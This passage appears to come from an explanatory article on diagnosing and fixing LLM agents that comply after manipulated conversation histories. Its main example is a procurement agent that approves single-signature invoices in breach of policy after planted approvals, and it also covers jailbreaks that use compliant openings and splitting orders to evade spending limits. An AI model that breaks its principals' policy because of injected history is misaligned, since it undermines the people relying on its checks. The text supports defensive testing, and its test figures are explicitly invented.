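Harmful replies fell from 23.5% to 9.9% on average across three models, and the success rate of five attacks fell from 37.4% to 20.9%. When the attack supplied a compliant opening, its success rate against Qwen3-8B fell from 60.0% to 23.5%, consistent with deeper refusal. Needless refusals stayed near zero, and scores on general tests changed by about three points at most. These gains came from models whose refusals had first been removed. Models with ordinary safety training already gave few harmful replies.

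The schedule also helped against attacks that add text to the request and leave the opening alone, so it may have improved more than depth. No test included earlier compliance. For the procurement agent, whose rule comes from the system prompt, an easier first step is to have it state the number of signatures before its verdict, or to restore the turn marker if one is missing between its actions.

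### What a successful remedy shows about the cause

Using a fresh instance should help under all four explanations, because it has no demonstrations to learn from, no approvals from which to infer a character, no earlier acts to match and no opening phrases to copy. It should also help if the transcript's length caused the problem, so its success would show only that something in the transcript mattered.

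Other remedies discriminate better. The entries below are predictions for the procurement agent, and the learned rule is the narrow one about single-signature invoices.

| Remedy | Learned rule | Persona | Consistency pressure | Shallow refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh instance without the history | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Refusal example placed last | Helps | Helps | Helps if the agent treats it as its own | Helps if the agent copies openings |
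| True reason for the earlier approvals | Little change | Helps | Helps somewhat | Little change |
| Approvals moved to another system's log | Little change | Helps somewhat | Helps | Little change |
| Verdict moved to the end of replies | Little change | Little change | Little change | Helps |

Suppose a tester gives each of four explanations a 25% chance. If a fresh instance is 95% likely to help under every explanation, seeing it help leaves each at 25%. But suppose moving the approvals to another log is 90% likely to help under consistency pressure, 30% under a persona and 10% under each of the other two. If the move helps, the probability of consistency pressure rises to 0.9/1.4, or 64%.

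The success of a training remedy is poor evidence for any one explanation. The method that stopped Gemma from adopting personas also eliminated the effect of compliant openings when Gautam and colleagues trained on those instead. If a successful remedy were enough to identify the cause, this method would confirm both the persona explanation and shallow refusal.

A remedy that fails can be more informative about the cause than one that works. If a fresh instance approved the large invoice 50% of the time, the agent's history could not be the cause of the higher rate, and the tester would have to look again at the prompt, the tools or the model version.

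### Treating the procurement agent

The invented test results suggested that the agent had learned a narrow rule from the transcript. The company rents its model, so it should first try adding a refusal example, which is easy to do and keeps the history. SafeEnd's harmful request would probably teach the agent little about signatures. A better example is an invoice from an unrelated supplier that has one signature, which the agent declines because the policy requires two. The company should label it as an example so that the agent doesn't report it as a real invoice, and should test it just before and just after the large invoice.

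The tester then repeats the comparison between planted approvals and invoices that the user only lists. Suppose the example lowers the approval rate for the large invoice from 50% to 27% after planted approvals, and from 31% to 22% when the small invoices are only listed. The effect of the earlier approvals, measured as the gap in log-odds between the two conditions, has shrunk from 0.80 to 0.27. The total fall after planted approvals is 0.99 in log-odds. Roughly half of that comes from the weaker effect, and the rest from the agent becoming stricter in general.

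The tester should also try a longer history. In the earlier results, twelve approvals raised the rate to 71%. If the example always subtracts 0.99 from the log-odds, the rate would still be about 48%. SafeEnd did better, keeping attack success at about 4% or less with 32 to 256 harmful demonstrations, but the procurement agent may behave differently.

Next come requests that the agent should grant. Some of these must depend on the history, such as an invoice whose second signature arrived in an earlier message. These results are also invented:

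| Request after the three approvals | No remedy | Refusal example | Fresh instance, no history | Fresh instance with a record of this invoice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large invoice, one signature | 50% | 27% | 20% | 21% |
| Large invoice, both signatures attached | 98% | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| Large invoice, second signature sent earlier | 95% | 91% | 20% | 94% |

Without the history, the fresh instance treats the third invoice as a breach. A short record of the signatures received for that invoice prevents this. The record should leave out the morning's verdicts, and preferably the other invoices too, since just listing them raised approvals from 20% to 31%.

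Leaving out history does not always harm ordinary work. In *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026), a method that curated the context and hid the old conversation scored 92% on 100 programming tasks, compared with 83% for the full history. Those tasks arrived in pieces that the method could combine into one request, which is easier than deciding which details of a morning's payments an auditor will need.

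A fresh instance can also miss harm that no single request reveals. *TRACE* (2026) notes that checking one turn at a time routinely misses evidence spread across a long run, and *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) requires a safeguard to act on harm that emerges only from the requests taken together. For example, an employee could split an order above the spending limit into ten invoices below it, and a fresh instance reviewing each invoice separately would find each one acceptable. Adding the supplier's total for the day to the record would expose the split without showing the instance any earlier approvals.

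If 27% is still too high, the company can require both the agent and a fresh instance to approve large payments. The invoice would then get through at most about 21% of the time, or about 6% if the two decisions were independent. They probably aren't, because the same model reads the same invoice. For a rule this precise, payment software that counts the signatures is a safer final check than either instance.

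Even with 400 runs per version, the drop from 98% to 96% has a margin of error of 2.4 points at 95% confidence, so the tester would need more runs to tell whether the refusal example had lowered the rate for correctly signed invoices.
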